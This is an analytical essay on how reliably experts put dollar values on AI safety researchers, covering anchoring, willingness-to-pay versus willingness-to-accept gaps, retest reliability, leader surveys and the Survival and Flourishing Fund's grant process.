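In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 MBA students six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student wrote the last two digits of their social security number, which are effectively random, as a dollar price. They said whether they would buy each product at that price, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to take both seriously.

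| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest digits offered about three times as much as those with the lowest. But both groups offered about 1.35 times as much for the rare wine as for the average wine, and more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than the trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the overall level of the answers is arbitrary but the answers are consistent with each other.

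They suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single value. Someone might accept anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one. If that person's number is 25, they could say yes or no to paying $25 for either bottle. If they say yes to the average wine, they have to value the rare one at more than $25 to be consistent. So a nearly random first answer sets the level of the later ones.

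Ariely and colleagues' next experiments used an unpleasant noise, which, like an AI safety researcher, has no retail price. They played it to 132 people at MIT, then asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and another group whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, in about the same ratios, and the gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

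In a later experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, each with a different suggested price. One group saw 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and the other saw them in reverse. By the third noise both groups had seen the same three prices, but those who started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who started with 90 asked for 63, so the first price still affected their answers more than the latest one did.

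An expert whose figures are all too high or too low by the same factor can therefore still pass every test of multiplicative consistency. Suppose two directors would each find any value between $200,000 and $2 million plausible for a senior researcher. The first has just read a budget with $300,000 in it and answers $400,000, while the second has just read one with $1.5 million in it and answers $1.6 million. Both consider a junior researcher worth a quarter as much, so they answer $100,000 and $400,000. Each director's answers are consistent, but if adding a junior researcher costs $200,000, only the second would think it worthwhile.

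This error doesn't matter when a funder only wants to rank projects valued by the same expert, because multiplying every value by four leaves the ranking unchanged. It matters when the funder compares a value with a cost, such as the $51,000 that MATS spends for each person it adds to the field. In Scott Alexander's survey, the median value of $1 million for a grantmaker was eight researchers. If an anchor had halved that to four, the implied price of a researcher would have doubled from $125,000 to $250,000, but the ratio between the values of a journalist and a researcher would have stayed the same.

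Ratios can also shift somewhat with the order of the questions. When Ariely and colleagues used longer noises, some students started with 100 seconds and worked up to 600, and others did the reverse. On average, the first group asked for 1.9 times as much money for the longest noise as for the shortest, and the second group asked for 2.6 times as much. Leaders who put a value on a junior hire before a senior one might likewise give a different ratio from leaders who start with the senior hire.

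### Smaller effects in later experiments

In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the social security experiment with common goods and found very weak effects. They found none for lotteries, and concluded that anchoring was real but small. *Replicating anchoring effects* (Collins, 2016) quotes this conclusion and their summary of other weak replications.

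Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated one of the noise experiments and reported that it did not replicate. In the blog post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) objected that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. A small replication can find no statistically significant effect and still not rule out one as large as the original.

A pooled estimate is more informative than either side of that dispute. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept, and measured the effect by the correlation between the anchor and the answer. The overall effect was moderate, and smaller than in the early studies. In the original social security experiment the correlations ran from 0.32 to 0.52, so the digits accounted for 10% to 27% of the variation in the answers.

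Anchoring is stronger in questions of fact, such as the height of a mountain, than in valuations. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, contrast the robust results for factual questions, which hold across 36 samples in one large replication project, with the inconsistent results for valuations. A researcher's value to AI safety lies somewhere between the two, because it depends on facts but nobody can look it up.

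*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results from all kinds of anchoring experiments. Answers from people who saw a high number and people who saw a low one differ by an average of 0.825 standard deviations, a large effect. The effect is weaker or absent when the number is random, when people see it only in passing, or when they have an incentive to be accurate. Numbers flashed too quickly to notice seem to have no effect. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a database of replications, records two failed high-powered attempts to reproduce one.

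Random digits are thus a poor model for what leaders see before a survey, which is more likely to be a plausible figure from a respected organisation. Leaders also aren't paid for accuracy. Both conditions tend to make a starting number affect answers more. If the average effect of 0.825 standard deviations applied to leaders' 2018 answers about senior hires, those who saw a high number would typically give answers 3.6 times as high as those who saw a low one. However, a leader who moves towards a plausible figure may be learning from real information in it.

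### Estate agents and judges

Experts might resist anchors because they know more. To test this, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had estate agents spend twenty minutes inspecting a house in Tucson, Arizona. All the agents received the same ten pages of information, including details of recent sales nearby, except for the listing price, which was up to 12% above or below a professional appraisal of $135,000. *Anchoring and Adjustment*, a textbook chapter by Scott Plous, describes the experiment.

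| Listing price | Recommended selling price | Reasonable purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $117,745 | $111,454 |
| $129,900 | $127,836 | $123,209 |
| $139,900 | $128,530 | $124,653 |
| $149,900 | $130,981 | $127,318 |

The listing price rose by $30,000 from the first row to the last, and the recommended selling price rose by $13,236, or 44% as much. Psychologists call this percentage the anchoring index. About three-quarters of the increase in the recommended price came between the two lowest listing prices. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations, so either the agents did not notice its influence or they did not want to admit it.

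A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 67% for agents and 86% for students, so expertise seems to have helped only a little. Real sales show a much smaller effect. In more than 14,000 transactions, setting the asking price 10% to 20% too high was associated with an increase of only $117 to $163 in the sale price of an average home. Unlike people answering a survey question about researchers, buyers can compare houses and walk away.

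A listing price can also be informative, because the seller may know something about the house. Studies of judges have tested less informative numbers. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked 167 US magistrate judges how much to award a badly injured plaintiff. Some first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case on the grounds that the damages did not exceed $75,000, the legal minimum for that court. The injuries were clearly worth more, so the request had no merit and should not have affected the award. The judges who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 for the others.

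In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals throw dice to determine the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case. The dice were loaded so that the demand was always either three or nine months. Participants who threw a nine proposed sentences of about eight months on average, and those who threw a three proposed about five.

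The dice experiment seems to have no published direct replication, but the broader finding has more support. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments*, by Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, reports studies of more than 600 trial judges in three countries, in which misleading reference numbers distorted both damages and sentences. Judges have to put a number on the seriousness of a crime or an injury without a market price to guide them, and leaders do much the same when they put a dollar value on a researcher's usefulness.

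Between 1985 and 1987, Plous asked more than 2,000 people how likely a nuclear war was. He first asked some of them whether the chance was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% or 99%. The high numbers raised people's estimates and the low number reduced them. Familiarity with nuclear issues or concern about them made no significant difference to this effect.

A funder also cannot easily identify the experts who resist anchors. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that the available tests do not reliably measure an individual's susceptibility. In three replications with 657 people, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that warning people about anchoring reduced it.

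### Losing a hire and gaining one

Wording can change an answer even when it contains no number. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 2002) compared 45 studies and found that, on average, people demanded about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The ratio was about ten for public goods, three for ordinary private goods and two for lotteries. A few very high ratios raise these averages, so Tunçel and Hammitt's later average of 3.28, from 76 studies, probably better reflects the typical gap. But AI safety research is more like a public good than a private one, so its gap may be larger.

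Part of the gap can be reasonable. An organisation with a budget of $2 million cannot pay $3 million for a researcher, but it can demand $3 million to give one up. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that standard theory also allows a large gap when a good has no close substitute. In the 2018 survey's scenario, the person would not work for anyone for three years, and a leader who could think of no adequate replacement might need a great deal of money to make up for the loss.

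Neither reason explains the results of an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990). They gave some students a mug and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. Other students, the choosers, had no mug and stated how much money they would find as attractive as getting one. Both groups would end up with either a mug or some money, yet the median was $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers, close to the $2.87 that buyers would pay. The sellers seem to have treated giving up the mug as a loss, and people tend to give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

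The gap does not always appear. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) found no gap for mugs when they trained people in the pricing procedure, gave them practice and kept their answers anonymous. John List (2003) found that experienced traders of sports memorabilia were much less reluctant than others to part with what they had. Leaders do not exchange colleagues for donations, so they have had neither kind of practice.

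People should therefore give a higher figure when asked what would compensate them for losing a hire than when asked what they would pay to gain the same person. The 2018 median for losing a junior hire was $450,000. If the average 3.28-fold gap applied to leaders' answers, they would pay about $137,000 to add an equally good person. A funder who could recruit and train someone for $200,000 would do so based on the first figure but not the second.

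80,000 Hours asked leaders what compensation they would need, but described the results as the donations they were willing to forgo to keep their staff. Leaders might well have named a smaller sum if 80,000 Hours had asked how much they would give up to keep someone, because that is a payment rather than compensation.

Respondents to the same survey gave a median of $2.5 million when asked what Open Philanthropy should pay to add a technical safety researcher. At leaders' own discount rate, the $3.0 million for three years of a senior hire would correspond to about $4.5 million for a whole career, which is 1.8 times that median. The gap between what people would accept for a loss and what they would pay to avoid it could explain all of this difference, but the two questions also concerned different people and different sources of money. Isolating the gap would require asking half of the leaders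 what they would accept for losing a particular colleague and the other half what they would pay to keep that colleague.

Losing someone can do harm that gaining someone does not make up for, such as the collapse of a half-finished project. A leader can identify such harms and estimate them separately. They are small for the field as a whole. If each doubling of the field is equally valuable, the value lost in going from 1,000 researchers to 999 is only 0.1% greater than the value gained in going from 1,000 to 1,001. A funder who cares about the whole field has little reason to value the loss three times as highly as the gain.

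### Choosing, pricing and filling in the blank

Asking people to price two projects instead of choosing between them can change which one comes out ahead. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) found such preference reversals among students in a laboratory. In one pair of bets, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier one offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The bets' average winnings are nearly identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair in which they had chosen the safer one.

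A common explanation is that people who have to answer in dollars pay more attention to the dollar amounts, so they anchor on the $16 prize and adjust too little for the low chance of winning it.

An AI safety funder could face a similar choice between a grant with a 90% chance of adding 10 researchers to the field and one with a 5% chance of adding 180. Both add nine on average. Advisers might vote for the safer grant but put a higher dollar value on the riskier one because it could add so many more researchers. The funder's decision would then depend on whether it counted votes or compared dollar values.

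Asking people to fill in a missing amount instead of choosing produces another kind of reversal, as with the two road safety programmes. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) argue that people who choose tend to go by the attribute they consider most important (here, lives saved) because that is easy to justify. People who fill in a number have to judge how much of one attribute makes up for the other, so they give the less important attribute more weight.

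Suppose one training programme adds 30 researchers for $3 million and another adds 20 for $1 million. An adviser who considers the shortage of researchers the main problem may choose the larger programme, which implies that the ten extra people are worth at least $200,000 each. If asked what the larger programme would have to cost to be as good as the smaller one, the same adviser may say $2 million. That answer implies $100,000 each and favours the smaller programme, but neither answer is necessarily the true one.

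People's preferences can also depend on whether they see the options together. Ariely and colleagues mention an experiment by Christopher Hsee and others about two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately preferred the first, apparently because they could not tell whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. Those who saw both preferred the second. Similarly, a grantmaker who scores applications one at a time may prefer a polished plan to train 10 people over a badly written plan to train 50, but prefer the larger plan when comparing the two side by side.

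### Importance weights and categories

Some funders avoid asking for a rate directly and ask advisers how important each criterion is. An importance weight still contains a tradeoff rate, because it says how much of one criterion makes up for another. A simple scoring rule for applications would be

score = w₁ × quality + w₂ × cheapness

where quality and cheapness both run from 0 for the worst application in the round to 1 for the best. The weights only make sense in relation to the difference between worst and best. Suppose the best application would produce one more year of good research than the worst, and costs range from $50,000 to $100,000. If the adviser gives both criteria equal weight, a research year is worth $50,000. In the next round, quality varies by the same amount, but costs range from $50,000 to $550,000. With equal weights a research year is now worth $500,000. An adviser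 who still thinks that it is worth $50,000 would have to make the weight on cheapness ten times the weight on quality.

People rarely adjust their weights that much. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber (1993) varied the range of an attribute and found that people adjusted their importance weights too little. Advisers who say in every round that "cost matters as much as quality" may believe they are being consistent, even though the price they put on research changes tenfold.

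The number of categories on the form also affects the weights. Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt (1988) found that people gave an attribute more weight in total when the researchers split it into parts. Craig Fox, Rebecca Ratner and Daniel Lieb (2005) found a similar effect when people divided money, including donations to charities. People tend to start by giving each listed option an equal share and then adjust too little.

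Suppose an adviser thinks technical research should get 30% of a $100 million safety budget, but gives answers halfway between that view and an equal split. If the form lists technical research, policy and training, the equal share is 33.3%, so the adviser gives technical research 31.7%. If the form splits technical research into two lines, their equal shares add up to 50%, so the adviser gives them 40% in total, which is $8.3 million more.

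### Cues in surveys of leaders and grant evaluators

Leaders who answered 80,000 Hours' survey in 2018 may have read the 2017 results. Some had also taken part in 2017 and were emailed the new survey to fill gaps. If Ariely and colleagues are right about first answers, the sum a leader named in 2017 could have anchored their 2018 answer more strongly than any published average.

The published figures do not clearly show such an effect. If everyone had moved a third of the way towards $1 million, the 2017 median for a senior hire, the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th would have fallen from 38 to about 11. Instead, it rose to 53, and the median moved away from $1 million, to $3.0 million. But 80,000 Hours had also published a mean of $8.2 million, and if some leaders remembered that figure instead, anchoring could have raised the median and left the spread wide.

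Comparing leaders who had read the old results with leaders who had not would help only a little, because the readers were probably more involved in the community and might have given different answers anyway. A better test would show the old results to a random half of the leaders before they answer and to the other half afterwards. With 27 leaders and answers as varied as in 2018, the ratio between the two groups' answers would be uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction. To narrow this to a factor of 1.5, the survey would need more than 200 leaders.

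Some questions supply a starting number. For example, leaders compared the other three funds with a $1,000 donation to the EA Community Fund. Leaders who started from $1,000 and adjusted too little would have rated the funds as more similar than they believed. An optional question asked them to suggest another fund and price it in the same way. Five of the seven suggestions that came with a price were between $400 and $1,000. This could reflect anchoring, but the question asked for funds that were similarly effective or better, so prices near or below $1,000 would be expected anyway. The survey could test for anchoring by reversing the comparison for half of the leaders and asking them what donation to the Community Fund would equal $1,000 to the global health fund. If the Community Fund typically comes out as 20 times as effective in the original version but only 5 times in the reversed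 one, the starting number has affected the answers.

In the 2022 experiment on Open Philanthropy's grants, Nuño Sempere saved participants time by giving them a briefing on the nine grants, which included some of his opinions. He writes in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* that this "might have led to some anchoring bias". Some participants complained that the summaries were partly subjective, and said they had used the links to sources and paid little attention to the opinions. Others found the opinions useful. Sempere was not very worried, because he had written the briefing in good faith and because anchoring on a sensible base rate can make a forecaster more accurate. If he repeated the experiment, he would give participants the facts first and show them more subjective summaries only after they had made their own judgments.

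What the participants said is weak evidence in either direction, since most of the estate agents also did not mention the listing price. The participants' later agreement doesn't settle the matter either. When Ariely and colleagues had students bid against one another to hear the noises, the bids within each group converged, but the level depended on the number the group had seen at the start. Six people who read the same briefing and then discuss it could also agree because they saw the same starting number.

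To measure the briefing's influence, Sempere could have included his opinion of each grant in only a random half of the participants' copies. If participants who read a favourable opinion of a grant gave it higher estimates, the opinions had an effect. The effect might not be a bias, since the opinions could have been right. To check for bias, he would also need to compare both groups' estimates with those of people who had studied the grants at length without seeing the briefing.

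## Do the answers hold over time and across experts?

An expert who ignores anchors and responds to quantity may still give a different figure next year, or disagree with every colleague. To test stability, researchers can ask the same people again and compare each person's two answers, which is called a retest. They can also survey a similar group and compare the averages. The group's answer may be stable even when individual answers aren't. For example, if half of the leaders in a survey double their figures and the other half halve them, the median may not move. Those individual changes could be acceptable to a funder who uses the average of thirty leaders, but not to one who relies on a single adviser.

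### The same people, asked again

*Stability of Willingness to Pay* (van der Pol, Watson and Boyers, 2024) reports the longest of the recent retests, in which 909 dental patients in Britain said what they would pay to have their teeth scaled and polished. They chose from a card with ten amounts between £0 and £75, once at the start and again after one, two and three years. The average stayed close to £20 throughout because about as many people went up as down. Only 15.6% of patients chose the same amount all four times, and 27% had a gap of at least three steps on the card between their lowest and highest choices, such as £10.50 and £20.

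These patients knew the treatment well, and most were used to paying part of its cost. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, asked about something less familiar, removing traces of drugs and pesticides from Swiss rivers and lakes. Among the 69 people whose answers they could compare across all three surveys, the average payment fell from 103 francs a year to 96 after six months and 84 after two years. Brouwer and colleagues count this as stable because the fall was not statistically significant, but with so few people, a real fall of 18% could easily go undetected.

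Respondents also chose between policies, with three options each time. They made the same choice 63% of the time after six months and 59% after two years. But when Brouwer and colleagues repeated a question within a single questionnaire, only 80% of people chose the same option again. That is about half as much switching as over two years, so perhaps half of the two-year change was noise rather than a change of mind. The order of the questions affected answers more than the passage of time did. In the last survey, people who stated a payment before making the choices gave an average of 157 francs, compared with 95 for those who stated it afterwards.

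People repeat a yes-or-no decision more reliably than an amount of money. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer when asked again whether they would want a test, but only 14 of 42 named the same amount they would pay.

Health economists usually measure how consistently people repeat their answers with an intraclass correlation. It is 1 if everyone repeats their answer exactly, and about 0 if one person's two answers are no closer than the answers of two different people. Robinson (2011), in *Test–retest reliability of health state valuation techniques*, collected postal questionnaires from 798 members of the public. For the time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in poor health, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.88, depending on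 the health state. For the person trade-off, they ranged from −0.17 to 0.82. Most of the correlations were above 0.50, but they were generally lower for the person trade-off, which is the method most similar to asking how many journalists are worth one researcher.

Rankings hold up better than tradeoff rates. In *Reconsidering the use of rankings in the valuation of health states*, correlations were calculated for each of 211 people across the health states they had judged. The median was 0.93 for rankings and 0.79 for time trade-offs. But rankings can also change at the extremes. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, 21 people in Lebanon valued health states by the risk they would take to escape them. When they repeated the task three to four weeks later, the correlation was 0.67, and six of the 21 had swapped the order of the two worst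 states.

The overall level of a person's answers may be the least stable part. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation* (2025) found moderate agreement when people repeated choices between pairs of health states. But the factor that sets the level of each person's whole scale had a correlation of only 0.12 between the two rounds, though group averages were similar. Money may also be a poor scale. In *The Comparability and Reliability of Five Health-State Valuation Methods* (1997), Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel had 104 students value 13 health states in five ways, including willingness to pay, which had low reliability and produced many contradictions.

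Nobody seems to have retested AI safety leaders on the value of a hire, but the health studies suggest how much their answers might change. If leaders' answers about senior hires varied as widely as they did in 2018 and the retest correlation were 0.8, half of the leaders would give a second answer that differed from their first by a factor of 1.9 or more. With a correlation of 0.5, that factor would be 2.8.

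*Does the Process of Deliberation Change Individuals' Health State Valuations* points out that a changed answer is a sign of poor reliability only if the person already held a value. If people form their values while they think, the new answer may be better considered. *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method* argues that flaws in earlier retests make their conclusions irrelevant to random error. At the least, a retest cannot separate random error from real changes in value, and people who remember their first answer may seem more reliable than they are.

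### Did the 2018 survey confirm the 2017 results?

80,000 Hours repeated most of its 2017 questions in 2018, found that the results "have not changed very much", and said this gave it more confidence in the earlier survey. For the value of a hire, only the means stayed close to their 2017 levels, falling by less than a fifth. The median tripled to $3 million for a senior hire and rose from $250,000 to $450,000 for a junior one.

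The senior means are close partly by coincidence, because the single answer of about $100 million made up more than half of the 2017 total. A mean that depends so heavily on one person is poor evidence that the group's opinion stayed the same.

Chance could explain the rise in the junior median but is less likely to explain the rise in the senior one. Given how much the answers varied, the medians of two separate samples of this size from the same population would differ at least threefold in only about one in thirty comparisons.

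Still, the tripling doesn't show that leaders changed their minds, because the question had changed from a hire who arrived three years late to one who couldn't work for anyone for three years. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' later recap noted that three years without any work could wipe out most of a person's lifetime impact, unless they found some other way to build their career. Leaders who read the 2018 question that way would have given higher figures without thinking any more highly of their staff. Identical medians wouldn't have proved that opinions were stable either, because the new wording could have raised the figures enough to offset a real fall in how much leaders valued staff.

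How many people answered both times also matters. 80,000 Hours names 17 organisations as taking part in 2017, and 16 of them took part again in 2018, but it does not say how many of the individuals were the same. If most were, similar answers could mean that they remembered their old figures or repeated the same mistakes, and a threefold change would suggest that their answers are unreliable. If most were new, the change could simply reflect who took part. The published 2017 results may also have influenced the 2018 answers, which would make agreement between the years weaker evidence of reliability.

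80,000 Hours could calculate and publish the correlation between the two years' answers for the people who responded both times. It promised not to share individual answers, but the correlation would not reveal anyone's figure.

Its claim holds up better for other questions. The median discount rate on donations was 14% in 2017 and 16% in 2018. Leaders' average rating of how much a lack of talent held them back rose from 2.6 to 2.8 out of 4. In both years, the median leader considered the Animal Welfare Fund a tenth as cost-effective as the EA Community Fund, and the Global Development Fund a twentieth.

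### A twentyfold gap in the price of a safety researcher

In 2018, the median leader thought Open Philanthropy should pay $2.5 million to add a technical safety researcher. In 2024, the median in Scott Alexander's *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* was $125,000. Sampling error cannot explain this twentyfold gap, because the 2018 median, though based on only 18 answers, is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. At least nine in ten of the 2018 leaders gave a figure above $125,000.

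However, the two surveys did not price the same thing:

- The 2018 researcher could get a job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The 2024 researcher was a typical graduate of a programme like MATS, and many such graduates could not get those jobs.
- Both questions concerned one more researcher, but they were six years apart. If the field grew in the meantime, one more person would add less to it. Alexander also specified a graduate "at the center, not the margin", so his figure is too high for the last person a programme admits.
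- In 2018 the money came from Open Philanthropy, which might otherwise have spent it on its least valuable grants. In 2024 it went to a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. If a dollar does more good there, a researcher is worth fewer dollars.
- The 2018 question was about a person joining the community, presumably for a career. One of Alexander's readers had to ask whether his questions meant a whole career of work, and another was unsure whether "creating" a researcher included all the earlier training that had made them a good candidate.
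- Leaders in 2018 named a sum for one researcher. Alexander's respondents named a number of researchers for $1 million. Anyone who agreed with the 2018 median would have had to answer 0.4 of a researcher, which is an awkward answer to give.
- The 2018 respondents led or worked at organisations that were short of staff. Alexander's were blog readers with experience in alignment.

A few moderate differences are enough to close most of the gap. Suppose a typical graduate does 40% as much good as someone who could join one of the three organisations, the growth of the field has halved the value of one more researcher, and a dollar does twice as much good with the grantmaker as it would have done at Open Philanthropy. The $2.5 million then becomes $250,000, and sampling error could account for the rest. These three numbers are made up, and some other values would leave a larger gap.

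Different groups of respondents can give very different answers to the same question. In 2018, 80,000 Hours also put its question about losing a hire to staff at animal welfare and global poverty organisations. The six respondents' medians were $275,000 for a senior hire and $37,500 for a junior one, about a tenth of what the other leaders had said. Their organisations may find staff more easily or have better uses for money, so both groups could be right about their own hires. Within Alexander's sample, however, the results did not change enough to be interesting when he separated people with policy experience from those with technical experience, or when he gave more weight to people who had more experience or whom he trusted more.

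The gap is therefore weak evidence that experts' rates are unreliable, but it is a good reason not to apply the $2.5 million figure to a typical MATS graduate or the $125,000 figure to someone a leading laboratory would hire.

### Disagreement about donation funds

Disagreement among experts is easier to interpret when they all answer the same question. In both surveys, leaders compared four donation funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety work. In 2017, 80,000 Hours found a 3,000-fold range in relative cost-effectiveness between the 10th and 90th percentiles, although the median estimates for the best and worst funds differed only twentyfold. The range was narrower in 2018. The table shows each fund's value per dollar, with the EA Community Fund set at 100.

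| Fund | Leaders, median | Leaders, 10th to 90th percentile | Staff from other causes, median | Both groups, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future | 167 | 16 to 283 | 100 | 100 |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | 3 to 107 | 133 | 23 |
| Global Development | 5 | 1 to 63 | 33 | 10 |

About two-thirds of the leaders considered the Long-Term Future Fund the best of the four funds, but 15% considered it the worst. 80,000 Hours wondered whether the organisers had invited too many people who focus on the long term. It recalculated the results with one vote per organisation, which changed little. Reweighting can't correct for organisations that didn't take part, so 80,000 Hours also asked 13 people who worked on animal welfare or global poverty.

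Adding the new group left the order of the funds much the same, except that the Long-Term Future Fund now tied with the Community Fund. The ratios changed more. By the median answers, a dollar given to the Long-Term Future Fund was worth as much as 33 dollars given to the Global Development Fund before the new group joined, and 10 dollars afterwards. If a donor had an offer to multiply any gift to the Global Development Fund by 20, they should decline it based on the leaders' medians but accept it based on the combined medians.

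80,000 Hours was somewhat reassured that about half of the new group thought the Community or Long-Term Future Fund was the best, since people usually favour their own field. But 80,000 Hours had picked people who identified as effective altruists before taking their jobs, so they may have heard the same arguments as the leaders. Some of the disagreement is also about values, such as how much animals or future generations matter, which facts about the funds wouldn't settle. Two people who price a safety researcher in donations to AI safety have less room to disagree about values.

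### Reviewers of the same application

Grant review is better evidence of how far experts agree when they share a purpose and read the same documents. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were, on average, no closer than ratings of different applications.

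All 25 applications had won funding, either at once or after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) show in *When zero may not be zero* that reliability can drop to zero when applications are nearly equal in quality, even if the reviewers are competent. This is because reliability depends on how much applications differ relative to how much reviewers differ. Using the full range of applications to two American funders, they estimated reliabilities above 0.6.

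An AI safety funder should therefore expect advisers to agree about which applications are hopeless and disagree about the order of a shortlist. The leaders' answers about funds fit this to some extent, since 63% of leaders put the Global Development Fund last, while first place was mostly split between two funds. But leaders can name any sum, whereas reviewers score on a short scale, so leaders may agree that a researcher is valuable and still name sums that differ a hundredfold.

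### Mean, geometric mean or median

When advisers disagree, a funder still needs one number, and the choice of average can decide whether a grant is made. If five advisers value one more safety researcher at $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $2 million and $10 million, the median is $200,000 and the mean is $2.47 million.

| Average | Value of a researcher | Fund at $300,000 each? | Fund at $1 million each? |
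|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $200,000 | No | No |
| Geometric mean | $457,000 | Yes | No |
| Arithmetic mean | $2.47 million | Yes | Yes |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if each of the five advisers' figures is equally likely to be the correct one. A one-in-five chance that a researcher is worth $10 million is worth $2 million by itself, and a funder who wants to do the most good on average should count it. This assumes that the adviser with the highest figure is as believable as the rest.

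Taking the geometric mean of the five answers assumes that they all estimate one value and that each is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor. A high answer is then stronger evidence of that adviser's error than of a real chance of a huge benefit. The method also requires that the advisers be about equally accurate and that none answer zero.

To use the median, the funder only has to assume that each adviser is as likely to be too high as too low, no matter how far off they are. The median also gives the same result as a majority vote on each price. For example, three of the five advisers would refuse to pay $300,000. The median's weakness is that it ignores an adviser who has a good reason for a very high figure.

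A single mistake can change some averages more than others. If the adviser who said $10 million meant $1 million and typed an extra zero, correcting the error would leave the median at $200,000, lower the geometric mean to $288,000 and cut the arithmetic mean to $670,000. A funder using the geometric mean would then decide against paying $300,000. Before choosing an average, the funder should ask that adviser how they arrived at the figure.

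### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Averages of many answers are more reliable than single answers only if the errors differ from person to person. An adviser's answer can be written as

log(answer) = log(true value) + b + eᵢ

where b is an error that all the advisers share and eᵢ is adviser i's own error. In the average of n answers, the individual errors partly cancel out, and their typical size falls in proportion to the square root of n. The shared error b stays the same size.

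If all the variation in the 2018 answers about senior hires came from individual errors, a typical leader's answer would be off by a factor of 4.7. The geometric mean of 25 leaders' answers would be off by a factor of 1.36, and that of 100 leaders' answers by 1.17. But if the wording of the question had made every answer three times too high, the average of 100 answers would still be about three times too high. In the Swiss survey, a larger sample would not have removed the gap between 157 and 95 francs, because the order of the questions caused the gap.

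Experts can also partly share errors, for example because they read the same reports or trust the same colleagues. If the errors of any two leaders have a correlation of 0.3, then 100 leaders are only about as informative as three with independent errors. Surveying more people from the same organisations then adds little.

Comparing leaders' answers or retesting them would not reveal an error they all share, such as the overconfidence in their own hires that 80,000 Hours suspected. People with other interests would be less likely to make that error. If donors, former employees and the heads of rival organisations all put a similar value on the same researcher, pride in one's own staff could not explain their agreement.

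## How have AI safety grantmakers used such rates?

Researchers have published many tradeoff rates from surveys of leaders, and a few funders and advisers say they use them, but there is little public evidence that a rate changed who received a grant. The best evidence comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund has organised grant rounds since 2019, mainly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

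Its advisers, called recommenders, judge how much good a further dollar would do at each organisation that has applied, and how quickly that value falls as the organisation receives more. Software then turns these judgments into grants. The recommenders don't say how many dollars a researcher is worth.

### From value curves to grants

A round has five steps:

1. Each recommender draws a curve for each application, showing the value of the next dollar at every possible size of grant. Economists call this a marginal utility function.
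2. The recommenders discuss the applications with one another and adjust their curves.
3. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct a further dollar.
4. The software allocates the money. As Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, describes it, everyone takes turns giving to the best opportunity that remains on their own curves. Mowshowitz was a recommender in 2025.
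5. Tallinn can make some final adjustments before deciding on the grants.

Suppose a single recommender has to divide a budget between applicants A and B. The recommender values the first dollar to A at 10 and the first dollar to B at 6, on any scale they like. Each further $100,000 lowers the value of the next dollar by 2. If a and b are the grants in hundreds of thousands of dollars, the curves are

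value of the next dollar to A = 10 − 2a

value of the next dollar to B = 6 − 2b

The first $200,000 goes to A. At that point A's next dollar is worth 6, the same as B's first, and the two applicants split any further money equally.

| Budget | Grant to A | Grant to B | Value of the next dollar to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 | 6 |
| $400,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | 4 |
| $600,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | 2 |

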